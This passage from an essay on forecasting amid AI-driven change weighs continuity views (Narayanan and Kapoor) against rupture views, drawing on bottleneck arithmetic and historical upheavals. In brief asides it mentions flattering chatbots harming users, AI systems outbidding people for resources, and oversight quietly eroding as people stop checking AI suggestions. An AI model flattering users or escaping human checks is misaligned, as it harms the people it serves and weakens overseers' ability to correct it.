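All of this depends on conditions that would be hard to meet. Developers would have to learn how to give AI systems the goals they intend, and one institution would have to either dominate or win the support of a large majority of the world's economic and military powers. Finnveden and colleagues say they are mostly arguing that lock-in is feasible, not that it is likely. *Weak point in "most important century"*, a post on the blog Cold Takes, lists lock-in among the weakest parts of the blog's own case that this century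 is unusually important, and calls the blog's earlier treatment of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy".

### Which relations would probably survive

Even the most alarming of these scenarios depend on some familiar causes, such as scarcity and rivalry, continuing to shape events. Kulveit and colleagues apply supply and demand when they describe AI systems outbidding people for land and energy. Carvalho's AI companies raise their prices because their customers have no alternative, and Zweibelson's superpowers race because each fears the other. A single dominant institution could end rivalry between states, but it would still have to choose between uses for the same land and energy. Physical limits are an even safer basis for forecasts because no government or AI can change them, although engineers are often wrong about where those limits lie.

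Causal relationships that depend on rulers needing people are much more vulnerable to advanced AI. Examples are the links between mass taxation and representation, strikes and reform, and population and military strength. These needn't all fail at the same time. Office work may be easier to automate than policing, so a government might stop depending on its citizens' taxes long before it could do without human police officers. Until then, the police could still refuse orders, and a forecast based on the government's need for public consent might hold up better than one based on its need for income tax.

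The pension authority's hidden assumption depends on both kinds of relation. Scarcity will still force the government of 2060 to choose between pensions and other spending. Actuaries can estimate the number of pensioners fairly well, but the pensioners' political influence may depend on how many people the government still needs. The revenue formula does not account for this.

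## The case that AI will extend existing trends

Many researchers expect institutions to absorb AI much as they absorbed electricity, television and the internet, which spread while governments went on paying pensions. People often call this view continuity, but they use the word for two claims, that society will change gradually and that measured trends will continue. These can conflict, because some of today's trends would transform society within a decade if they continued.

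### Gradual change and continuing trends

METR found that the length of tasks AI agents can complete was doubling every seven months, and it reached nearly five hours in late 2025. If that trend continued, an agent in late 2035 could complete a task that would take one person roughly 350 years of full-time work. Output in rich countries has grown by about 2% a year, and if that trend continued too, output would be only 22% higher by 2035. Anyone who extends both trends has to explain why such capable agents would add so little to output.

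"Gradual" is also a loose word, since it can describe growth that a pension authority would hardly call slow. Sarma and colleagues report that the AI researcher Paul Christiano calls a takeoff slow if the economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, which no large economy has ever sustained.

Gradual change can also break a relation that a forecast depends on. Suppose the wage share falls from 0.6 by one percentage point a year. No single year would look unusual, but after 30 years the share would be 0.3. A model that fixed it at 0.6 would then predict twice the revenue the authority collected. But gradual change gives people time to respond. Actuaries who saw the share reach 0.5 after ten years could raise contributions long before the money ran short.

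### Kurzweil's exponential and Modis's S-curve

Ray Kurzweil expects change to accelerate because he expects existing exponential trends to continue. As Fisher and Severini explain, he accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, in which growth is slow, then fast, then slow again as the technology nears its limits. But he argues that a new technology then takes over and follows a steeper S-curve. This "cascade of S-curves" adds up to steady exponential growth, which he calls the Law of Accelerating Returns.

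Suppose that each kind of computer chip can reach at most ten times the performance of the one before, and that a new kind arrives every ten years. No single kind improves for long, yet performance rises tenfold every decade. But if the next kind arrives 20 years late, progress stalls for 20 years, and the earlier performance curves can't be used to predict when it will arrive. Kurzweil's law assumes that a successor always arrives on time. He supports it by tracing the same pattern back through the evolution of brains to the first chemical structures after the Big Bang, but a longer list of past successors doesn't explain what would produce the next one.

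In 1904, the historian Henry Adams made a similar leap from the rate at which coal extraction was doubling to a general "Law of Acceleration". He later predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Coal output stopped doubling at its old rate within a few years.

Theodore Modis, whose research supplied much of the data for Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), argues that anything subject to competition eventually meets limits, as an animal population does when it runs short of food. He thinks Kurzweil has mistaken the middle of one large S-curve for an exponential. Kurzweil replies that they disagree only about how long the curves will take to level off.

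Early data can't settle that disagreement. Take something that starts at 1, at first doubles at regular intervals, and has a ceiling C. After n of those intervals, an S-curve gives:

size = C / (1 + (C − 1) / 2^n)

After three intervals the size is 7.5 if the ceiling is 100 and 7.9 if the ceiling is 1,000, so ordinary measurement error could hide the difference. After ten intervals the sizes are 91 and 506.

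Modis ran into this problem himself when he fitted an S-curve to internet adoption in 2005. He estimated that adoption would level off at around 72% of the population, but about 92% of Americans now use the internet. As Fisher and Severini acknowledge, he had offered the figure as a rough illustration. But adoption was an easy case for his method, because a share of the population can't exceed 100%. Nobody knows whether technology as a whole has a ceiling, or where it would be.

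Fisher and Severini object that both men treat very different processes as examples of one natural pattern. Forecasting whether growth in AI's effects will slow requires knowing what would slow it, and neither curve shows that.

### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, then both computer scientists at Princeton University, classed AI with electricity and the internet as a "normal" technology in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect it to transform the economy over decades, because its effects depend on four processes that run at different speeds. Invention produces new methods, innovation turns them into products, adoption is the decision to use a product, and diffusion is its spread through the economy as organisations, laws and habits change around it.

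Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, *AI as Normal Technology*, give an example of each stage, a way to measure it and the main things that slow it down.

| Stage | Example | Measured by | Slowed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding into the same ideas |
| Innovation | An AI code editor | Experiments on how much it helps users | The work of making a product reliable |
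| Adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | The time people need to learn |
| Diffusion | Software tailored to each user | Economic statistics | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

Reliability is a separate problem from ability. In a paper on AI agents, Kapoor, Narayanan and their coauthors suggest measuring reliability separately from accuracy because reliability has lagged behind (described in Berkman Klein Center, 2026). Suppose an agent processes 10,000 invoices a month and gets 98% of them right. If nobody can tell which 200 are wrong, an employee has to check all 10,000, and the firm may save very little. An agent that got only 95% right but flagged its doubtful cases could be worth more.

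At the adoption stage, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish having access to AI from using it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they report that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. Narayanan's slides cite an estimate that about 40% of American adults used generative AI but it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

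They also dismiss the best-known evidence of rapid adoption, that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. They argue that these were largely curious early adopters, and that a year later the total had apparently only doubled. This was a fair criticism of that statistic, but more than a billion people now use AI. Their stronger point is that two months is far too short for people to change how they work.

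The standard comparison for AI's diffusion is electric power. In *The Dynamo and the Computer*, the economic historian Paul David (1990) asked why electric motors took so long to raise productivity in factories. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long shafts that drove every machine by belts. Many owners at first replaced the engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts, which gained them fairly little. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work and put up lighter, single-storey buildings. But that meant rebuilding the factory, which few owners wanted to do while the old one still made money. An article from the IMF (2025) describes the same pattern in steam power, which moved workers into factories, and in computers, which required firms to reorganise their administration.

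A law firm that gives its staff a chatbot and changes nothing else resembles the factory with one big motor. The comparison is imperfect because a firm can reorganise software much faster than it can put up a building, but it fits better where many parties have to change together. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the harm from the delay is obvious.

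Narayanan also thinks slow adoption will hold back innovation. He argues that models have already learned what they can from the internet, so they now have to learn by doing, as self-driving cars did over decades. The mathematical results of 2026 show that this limit doesn't apply everywhere, since a model can practise writing proofs with a proof checker without anyone adopting it. The limit probably still matters in medicine or management, where feedback comes from patients and customers.

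Narayanan and Kapoor still consider AI's effects hard to forecast. They think that even if AI stopped improving, its social effects three to five years from now would be "anyone's guess". AI companions, and the harm that flattering chatbots do to some users, surprised most observers. They don't try to describe the world beyond the period their essay covers, which they say would be like predicting computers at the start of the Industrial Revolution. The best-known case for continuity therefore gives a pension authority a reason to expect slow change, but no estimate of the wage share in 2060.

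Narayanan does make one prediction that matters for the pension formula, which is that most human work will become specifying what AI should do and keeping it under control. If employers pay people for that, "wage" will keep its meaning even though hardly anyone does the same job as before. Workers' share of national income might not stay at 0.6, though, since a few people might be able to supervise many machines.

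### The arithmetic of bottlenecks

A simple formula shows why speeding up one part of a process may do little for the whole. If AI makes a share a of the work k times as fast and leaves the rest alone, then:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − a) + a/k)

Suppose a new drug takes 12 years to develop, four for discovery and eight for trials. If AI makes discovery ten times as fast, development still takes 8.4 years. Even instant discovery would only cut the total to eight years.

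Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also use drug trials as an example, but they complain that people tend to stop thinking once they have found the bottleneck. They ask whether computer simulations could replace some tests and whether regulators could work differently. In November 2026 they founded a research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab, to study such questions. If the lab succeeds, it will remove some of the obstacles that lead them to forecast slow change.

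Software provides the clearest recent evidence of a bottleneck. In research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match. MIT Sloan described the research in September 2026 in "AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?"

If coding became 2.8 times as fast and releases rose to 1.3 times their old number, the formula implies that coding was roughly 36% of the work of a release. The rest would be deciding what to build, testing it, and getting people to agree. On those assumptions, infinitely fast coding would raise releases by only about 56%. The real figure could easily be higher, because 180% is the top of a range and a single release may now contain more than it used to. AI agents can also test software and help plan it, so the other 64% of the work may speed up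 too. Downloads are harder to increase because they depend on how much new software people want.

This evidence is more useful than older studies of programmers. Sarma and colleagues describe a trial by METR in which experienced developers were 19% slower with the AI tools of early 2025, though they believed the tools had made them 20% faster. AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, so the finding of a slowdown is out of date. But the developers misjudged their own speed, which is still a reason to prefer counts of finished products to developers' impressions.

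Daron Acemoglu applied similar arithmetic to the whole economy in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024):

productivity gain = share of the economy in affected tasks × average cost saving in those tasks

He took from earlier studies that AI could affect about 20% of tasks, weighted by their value, and that firms would find it profitable to automate about 23% of those within ten years. Multiplying the two gives 4.6% of the economy. Experiments suggested that AI saved about 27% of labour costs in such tasks, which he converted to about 14.4% of total costs, since labour is only part of the total. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a gain of about 0.66% over the decade. He lowered that to 0.53% to allow for tasks that are harder for AI to learn.

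The formula is sound for small changes, but the inputs are based on the AI of 2023. The 23% came from a study of computer vision, and the cost savings came from tools that helped people write or answer customers. AI that could do most economically valuable work would affect far more than 20% of tasks. If firms used it for half the economy and halved costs there, the same formula would give 25%. That would be a parameter change. People who quote 0.66% as evidence against a transformation have mostly assumed that the inputs will stay the same.

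Bottlenecks also affect who gets the income. A product might require ten tasks in fixed proportions, each done by people at a cost of 1. If AI takes over nine of them at a hundredth of the cost, those nine cost 0.09 in total and the last still costs 1, so people still receive about 92% of the money spent on the product. When AI takes over the last task, they receive nothing.

Fixed proportions are an extreme assumption. If customers could manage with less of the human task, the wage share would fall earlier and more smoothly. But the example shows how bottlenecks could keep the wage share high through decades of automation, and how it could then collapse once the last bottlenecks were automated. Forecasters who took the stable decades as proof of a stable relation would then be badly wrong.

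### Diffusion and national power

Military planners can also argue for continuity. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), argues that countries have gained power from new technologies more by spreading them widely, which takes suitable institutions, than by inventing them first. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in chemicals, but the United States trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers, who spread new machinery through many industries. If Ding is right, a navy forecasting a rival's strength in 2060 should study the rival's technical colleges and firms more closely than its best laboratory.

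That advice would be much weaker if AI systems could do the engineers' work. A country with few engineers but plenty of computing power might then spread the technology anyway, so Ding's relation between skills and power would be liable to a structural break. The relation should hold as long as firms still need people to install and adapt AI.

In *The Path of Most Resistance* (2025), Dumbacher, a nuclear security fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, expects AGI to add to the existing security landscape without replacing it. Dumbacher classifies AGI as information technology, which has no military effect until someone connects it to hardware such as a fighter jet or a pipeline. Governments have agreed to treaties on many "kinetic" technologies, which do physical damage directly, including chemical weapons and nuclear fission. They have agreed only to voluntary norms for the internet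 and to nothing for automation. Dumbacher expects governments to treat AGI like the internet because its harms are hard to see and its uses are ambiguous, so leaders feel less urgency about giving up an advantage.

This causal forecast has a plausible mechanism, but it is based on nine technologies, and some fit badly. Autonomous weapons are on the kinetic list but have led only to a political declaration. The radio spectrum is on the other list but has long had binding international rules.

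Dumbacher argues more broadly that old dangers persist when new ones appear. Countries still worried about aircraft and warships after 1945. But although nuclear weapons added to the old dangers rather than replacing them, they still broke the relation between a country's population and its safety from invasion. AGI could likewise leave all existing dangers in place and change how they relate to one another.

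### Small changes that add up

Amarda Shehu, a computer scientist and the chief AI officer of a large public university, thinks people will recognise AGI only in retrospect. In *Beyond the AGI Spectacle*, she describes AGI as a cumulative change in infrastructure, in which nobody ever decides to hand over control. For example, a scheduling assistant first proposes meeting times and later confirms them. Another system suggests which tasks deserve attention, and people stop checking its suggestions after accepting hundreds of them.

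Shehu considers the most important variable to be "absorption capacity", the rate at which an institution can take in new AI, update its rules and still oversee what the systems do. Companies update their models within weeks, while a university takes years to revise a curriculum. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect slow institutions to delay AI's effects, but Shehu has watched a university start using the systems before writing rules for them. If that is common, AI may change even slow institutions quickly, and without anyone supervising the change.

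Shehu mainly fears "epistemic drift", in which people gradually lose the ability to check how important decisions are made. They can still measure how often a system was right in the past, but they can't follow its reasons. Suppose a pension authority used an AI system that had forecast revenue accurately for 15 years. As Lucas pointed out about economists' models, a good short-term record is little evidence that the underlying relations will last. The system might have assumed a constant wage share, and actuaries who couldn't follow its reasons would learn this only when the assumption failed.

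The essay relies more on Shehu's own observations than on systematic data, so it can't show how common such handovers are. But it is an example of how someone can reject the idea of a sudden singularity and still expect people to gradually lose the ability to explain how their society works, which would be quite close to an epistemic rupture.

### If AI could remove its own obstacles

The most serious objection to the normal-technology view is that earlier technologies couldn't help with their own adoption, whereas a sufficiently capable AI system might, for example by redesigning the company that uses it. Sarma and colleagues describe the argument that such systems would adapt to each organisation, learn on the job and solve the problems that were delaying their use. The feedback loop in Tom Davidson's model would also speed up adoption. If this is right, the decades that electricity took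 to spread are a poor guide to how quickly AGI would.

GPT-5 already provides a modest example. Few people used thinking models when they had to select them from a menu. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves report that use rose dramatically when OpenAI released GPT-5, which switches to a thinking model automatically. The product change removed the obstacle without requiring users to learn anything.

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel dismisses slow diffusion as an explanation for firms' limited use of AI, calling it "cope". He thinks firms had been slow to use AI because it lacked the abilities they needed. He borrows the AI researcher Steven Byrnes's argument that skilled immigrants fit into an economy almost at once, and AGI by definition could do whatever they do. It could also read all of a company's messages and documents in minutes, which no new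 employee can.

Patel and his opponents can therefore make different forecasts from the same slow adoption. If people and institutions are the obstacle, better AI will speed up adoption only a little. If the obstacle is missing abilities, adoption could stay slow for years and then become very fast, so the slow years would not be evidence against a sudden change later.

The comparison with immigrants also suggests that AI could affect workers before firms reorganise. An employer who hires an immigrant usually puts him in an existing job, and could do the same with an AI agent. Replacing a clerk with a cheaper machine, with everything else unchanged, may raise total output only slightly, as replacing a steam engine with one big electric motor did. But it moves income from the clerk to the owners straight away, so the wage share could fall well before the productivity gains arrive.

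*AI is not normal technology* objects that Narayanan and Kapoor infer from AI's gradual impacts that it is continuous with past technologies. The conclusion doesn't follow, since a technology unlike any before it could also have gradual effects at first. Narayanan and Kapoor have partly answered this by explaining that they don't sort technologies into normal and abnormal, and that their claim is about the chain of causes between an ability and its effects. But that reply depends entirely on whether the chain stays the same when the technology can act on the later stages itself.

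They answer that many of the limits on AI come from outside the technology. Improving its own design doesn't give an AI system a medical licence, a change in liability law or the results of a five-year trial. The comparison with immigrants supports their point, because a foreign surgeon may wait years for permission to practise. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi's *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), which also rejects the idea of a singularity, argues that we shouldn't expect AGI to produce a truly "post-human bureaucracy". If so, governments would still need people, and the link between taxation and representation would be safer than the theory of gradual disempowerment implies.

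This answer works better for some obstacles than for others. If a firm doesn't know how to reorganise its work, AI could supply that knowledge. But getting past laws and licensing rules requires somebody's consent, and a more capable AI can only increase what people lose by refusing. Most office work, however, needs no licence. Suppose laws protected a third of all wages and AI took over the rest, with total output unchanged. Wages would fall from 0.6 of output to 0.2, even though the laws had worked as intended.

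Narayanan and Kapoor also write that many of the limits "are (and should be)" external, so their thesis is partly a recommendation that people keep control of how AI enters hospitals, courts and offices. That may be wise, but a forecaster still has to estimate whether people will keep control when their competitors don't. Kulveit and colleagues gave reasons to expect competition to weaken such limits.

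Narayanan and Kapoor have changed their views most on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. In September 2025 they wrote that researchers were nowhere near it, and that external limits would stop it from producing superintelligence anyway. By November 2026 Kapoor and colleagues took it seriously enough to make measuring progress towards it a main line of their research. They think AI has improved much more on tasks with checkable answers than on open-ended ones. To test this, they had frontier agents write research papers, which expert reviewers clearly rejected. In *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), the language model researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that models now help to improve their successors but doubts that this leads to a fast takeoff.

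The rejected papers are evidence of the limits of AI agents in 2026, but AI already does a growing share of the leading laboratories' research. A forecast for 2060 based on these limits assumes that they will last through 34 more years of improvement, which Narayanan and Kapoor don't promise. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk at a machine-learning conference in July, Narayanan (2026) said that their framework is correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for instance through recursive self-improvement. He added that no milestone inside a laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work. In their 2025 guide, he and Kapoor conceded that their thesis might be wrong, that self-improving AI would make this more likely, and that if they were wrong, they would probably be completely wrong rather than slightly wrong.

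## How forecasts fared across earlier upheavals and in AI so far

Narayanan and Kapoor base their case on how earlier technologies spread, while people who expect a rupture point to times when a long-standing pattern ended. Past upheavals are a useful test because some forecasters recorded what they expected and why. We can use those records to work out whether an input surprised them, a causal relation they relied on stopped holding, or a category they used lost its meaning.

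### Malthus and the industrial economy

In 1798 Thomas Malthus, an English clergyman, published *An Essay on the Principle of Population* to refute writers who expected living standards to improve without limit. He argued that when more people farm the same land, each extra worker adds less food, so wages fall. Low wages delay marriages and raise deaths until the population stops growing. If wages rise, more children survive, and the larger population brings wages back down.

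For centuries, English history fitted the idea that wages fall as population grows. The Black Death of 1348–49 killed at least a third of the population, and real wages (what a day's pay could buy) roughly doubled over the next century. They fell again as the population recovered. But between 1801 and 1901 England's population grew about three and a half times, and real wages still roughly doubled.

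A simple formula, with an invented exponent, shows the size of the failure:

wage = A × population^(−0.5)

A stands for everything else that affects how much a worker produces. If A is fixed, multiplying the population by 3.5 cuts the wage by 47%. A follower of Malthus who knew the 1901 population in advance would therefore have predicted that the wage would fall by about half from 1801 to 1901, but it roughly doubled.

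A had risen because of better machines and the railways and steamships that brought grain from America. An economist who had treated A as an input could call this a parameter change. But the link between income and births also failed. From the 1870s English families had fewer children as they grew richer, and the average fell from about five per woman to about two by the 1930s. No value of A accounts for that, so this was a structural break, and the model's good fit over the preceding centuries did not indicate that it was coming.

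Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, placed industrialisation in a much longer series. In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), he fitted estimates of world output over two million years with three modes of steady growth. Output doubled every 224,000 years under hunting, every 909 years under farming and every 6.3 years under industry. (The world economy has grown more slowly than that last figure because, in his model, it is still a mixture of farming and industry.)

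A forecaster in 1700 who extended the farming-era trend to 2026 would have expected world output to grow by 28%, but it grew more than a hundredfold. Industrialisation was a parameter change for anyone forecasting only world output, because growth stayed exponential at a far higher rate, but it was a structural break for anyone forecasting wages from population. Whether an upheaval counts as a parameter change or a structural break therefore depends on the forecast.

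The economy grew about 250 times as fast under farming as under hunting, and about 140 times as fast under industry as under farming. Another jump of that size would make the economy double every nine to 16 days. Hanson wrote that his data only weakly suggested such a jump within a century. His caution is justified, because he had only two transitions to work from and figures for early world output are mostly guesses about population.

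### Nuclear weapons and the end of the Cold War

Nuclear weapons broke the link between a country's population and its safety from invasion, as North Korea shows. As early as 1946, the American strategist Bernard Brodie wrote that the chief purpose of armed forces had so far been to win wars, but from then on would have to be to avert them. He had no data on wars between nuclear powers, so he reasoned from the bomb's destructive power and the lack of a defence against it. This suggests that forecasters can sometimes predict what follows a structural break if its mechanism is simple enough.

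Forecasts about how nuclear weapons would spread did worse. In 1963, when four countries had them, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 might have them in the 1970s. Nine do now. His fear assumed that most countries able to build a bomb would build one, which had never been true. Many capable countries chose not to, partly because alarm like Kennedy's led to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. A model that was always wrong can miss by as much as one that has stopped working, so a failed forecast isn't by itself evidence that an upheaval made a working model unreliable.

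The novelist and physicist C. P. Snow warned in 1960 that some nuclear bombs would go off within ten years. His forecast failed, but it's hard to say how wrong he was about the risk. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1% a year since 1945, the chance of avoiding one for 81 years would still have been 44%.

The end of the Cold War upset expectations based on past Soviet behavior. In early 1989, there were three clear precedents for how Moscow would respond to revolt in Eastern Europe. Soviet tanks had crushed uprisings in East Germany in 1953 and Hungary in 1956, and ended reform in Czechoslovakia in 1968. This time Moscow kept its troops in their barracks, communist governments fell across the region, and the Soviet Union dissolved two years later.

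In *International Relations Theory and the End of the Cold War* (1992), the historian John Lewis Gaddis asked why scholars had been so unprepared for the Cold War to end. He went through theories based on measuring states' behaviour, on the structure of the international system and on long-term historical change, and found that none had led anyone to expect it. He thought theorists had copied an outdated picture of physics, in which a few variables and fixed laws determine the outcome, and had ignored the fact that people learn and change their minds. Defenders of the theories could fairly answer that a claim about how states usually behave survives one exception, but the theories still offered little help with the event that mattered most.

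This episode contained all three kinds of change. Revolts stopped leading to Soviet intervention, which was a structural break. Kenneth Waltz's theory that a world of two superpowers is stable took the number of superpowers as an input. That input changed, but the theory may still describe a world of two superpowers correctly. Forecasts of Soviet military spending for 1995 met a conceptual break because the Soviet Union no longer existed.

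A few people did expect the Soviet Union to collapse. The dissident Andrei Amalrik asked in a 1970 book whether it would survive until 1984. His date was only seven years too early, but he wrongly expected a war with China to cause the collapse.

### Why three upheavals don't give a base rate

These cases are too few for a precise estimate of how often the rules change. Industrialisation, nuclear weapons and the end of the Cold War make three upheavals in the 228 years since Malthus wrote, or 1.3% a year. At that rate, the chance of reaching 2060 without another is 64%. But the usual 95% interval for the rate runs from about 0.3% to 3.8% a year, which puts the chance between 27% and 91%.

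Even that range is too narrow, because it assumes a fair sample. Writers remember these events because they upset famous forecasts, and nobody lists the relations that held for another decade. Adding electrification, antibiotics and the contraceptive pill would double the rate, while starting the count in 1348 would lower it.

*How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), finds that supporters of long-range forecasting cite a few old forecasts that now look prescient, while skeptics cite a few that failed badly. Examples of both are easy to find. As an example of a precise forecast, the foundation quotes one from 1980 that put world population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, which was only about 3% too high.

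Track records also tend to leave out forecasts whose concepts later stopped applying. Open Philanthropy notes that a variable an agency measures reliably when someone makes a forecast may no longer be reliable when the forecast comes due. Researchers usually have to discard such forecasts because they can't check them. The scored forecasts could therefore look fairly accurate even if many of the original questions had stopped making sense.

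A single rate of forecast failure across upheavals would be of limited use to a pension authority, because the same upheaval can make forecasts unreliable in one country but not in another. The end of the Cold War had little effect on British death rates, so actuaries in London could keep using their mortality tables. Actuaries in Moscow had to discard theirs, because men's life expectancy in Russia fell by about six years between 1990 and 1994.

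### Forecasts that researchers scored systematically

Forecasts recorded before anyone knew the outcome provide a better test. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, scored predictions up to 25 years ahead. The psychologist Philip Tetlock had collected them from 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. The forecasters gave the probability that particular countries would openly become nuclear powers within five, ten and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged whether particular borders would change through secession, war or negotiation.

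The researchers used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. A perfect score is 0, and always forecasting 50% gives 0.25. The scores below are averages over the three horizons.

| | Nuclear weapons | Borders |
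|---|---|---|
| Questions | 42 | 40 |
| Share that changed within 25 years | 12% | 23% |
| Average score, specialists | 0.034 | 0.097 |
| Average score, other forecasters | 0.057 | 0.092 |
| Specialists' forecasts above 50% that proved wrong | 23% | 24% |
| Others' forecasts above 50% that proved wrong | 45% | 27% |

Specialists on nuclear weapons clearly had useful knowledge, because they beat even a rule that always gave the true frequency of change, which nobody could have known in advance. Specialists on borders did no better than other forecasters, and errors about borders grew with the length of the forecast about two and a half times as fast as errors about nuclear weapons. So long-range forecasting can work, but expertise in a subject doesn't guarantee that it will.

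Tetlock and colleagues tested forecasters on variables that change slowly, and they describe the questions as easy and the period of history as placid. The samples were tiny, and forecasters spent about a minute on each country. They answered in steps of 0.1, so 65% of all the answers were zero.

They also checked how the scores would have changed if a catastrophe had broken the old pattern, which can make the most accurate forecasters the least accurate. In 1997 the nuclear specialists put the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat within ten years at 5% on average, and the others put it at 13%. None was used, so the specialists scored better. If one had been used by 2007, the specialists' average score on these questions would have been worse than the others', at 0.85 against 0.73.

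Forecasts of military technology gave more encouraging results. Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, reviewed forecasts from the 1990s about what technology armies would have by 2020. Expert assessors used published information to judge how far each forecast had come true, and rated overall accuracy as quite high. Forecasts about gathering and processing information did much better than those about physical effects, such as new kinds of weapon. Many of the original forecasters were writing because the Soviet collapse had made older plans useless, yet their expectations about technology were still largely accurate, so engineering trends can continue through a political upheaval. But the study covered only which technologies would exist, and military planners also need to know who would win using them.

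*Discontinuous Progress Investigation*, by the research group AI Impacts, examined 38 technological trends for sudden jumps, including the speed of travel and the size of ships. It found ten events that each brought more than a century's worth of progress at the previous rate, on at least one measure. The first nuclear weapons brought about 7,000 years' worth in energy per kilogram of explosive, but no clear jump in energy per dollar. The researchers sought out trends likely to contain jumps, so jumps are probably rarer in technology as a whole.

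A jump in a trend is also different from a break in a causal relation. Another of the ten was the *Great Eastern*, a steamship of 1858 that was far larger than any before it. It lost money, and shipping changed little. Steam engines, by contrast, improved gradually over many decades and helped to end Malthus's relation between population and wages. Forecasters who wait for a sudden leap in AI's abilities could therefore miss the change that matters to a pension forecast.

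### The record on AI

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, organised a contest in which professional forecasters predicted the best scores that AI would reach on several benchmarks. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the best model at the time scored about 7%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022 and about 50% by 2025, but a Google model reached 50.3% in June 2022. The forecasters also expected 57.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and the result was 67.5%. However, they were slightly too optimistic about how accurately image classifiers would label deliberately distorted pictures.

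AI researchers also changed their forecasts quickly. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median date for machines outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, and the median date for the full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. Sarma and colleagues report that different wording can shift such answers by ten to 15 years, but the two surveys asked essentially the same questions, so wording is a poor explanation here. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT between the surveys is a more likely one. Nobody can check either forecast yet, but researchers who had already accounted for coming advances shouldn't have had to move the first date by 13 years after only one year.

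The largest set of resolved forecasts comes from the tournament that Clancy drew on for his lowest estimates of yearly risk. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people took part in 2022, and 38 of the questions had resolved by mid-2025. Some participants were specialists in AI, biology, climate or nuclear war, and others were "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of forecasting world events. The two groups were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions.

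Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the specialists. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, AI scored much higher than they expected on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, a test of reading long texts. The specialists had assigned a probability of about 21% to the MATH results that occurred, and the superforecasters about 9%. Across those three benchmarks and an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, the average probabilities were 24.6% and 9.7%. These four questions can't establish how good any forecaster is, because one surprise about language models would affect all of them. But the results do weaken the case for the very low yearly risks that Clancy took from the same people.

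Superforecasters do well on most questions partly because they start from how often things have changed before. That habit works while the past is representative, but it may have held them back in forecasting AI.

Most forecasters have continued to underestimate AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with actual progress over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most and AI experts less so, while the heads of AI companies had mostly been a little too optimistic. Someone who expected what company leaders promised within six months to take six to 18 months would have forecast well. Todd had argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, but found that his own forecasts had also been too slow.

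Some forecasts have instead overestimated the pace of AI progress. Kokotajlo's scenario *AI 2027* made detailed predictions about that pace. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress on the measurable ones was about 65% as fast as predicted, and in July 2026 they raised the estimate to about 75%. At those rates, a year of progress in the scenario actually takes 16 to 18 months. They were grading their own work, but the predictions were specific enough for others to check.

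*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the website AI Forecast Ledger, seems to contradict Todd. By September the site had graded five prominent predictions and found that only one, the Olympiad gold medal by 2025, had come true. The four misses include Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. But the site tracks the most publicized claims, which tend to be the boldest. It also counts a prediction that comes true a year late as a miss, while Todd would give it considerable credit.

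### Forecasts about mathematics

Forecasts are unusually easy to check in mathematics, because people had predicted when famous problems would be solved and a proof checker can settle whether a proof is valid. On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The proof ran to about 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several checkers.

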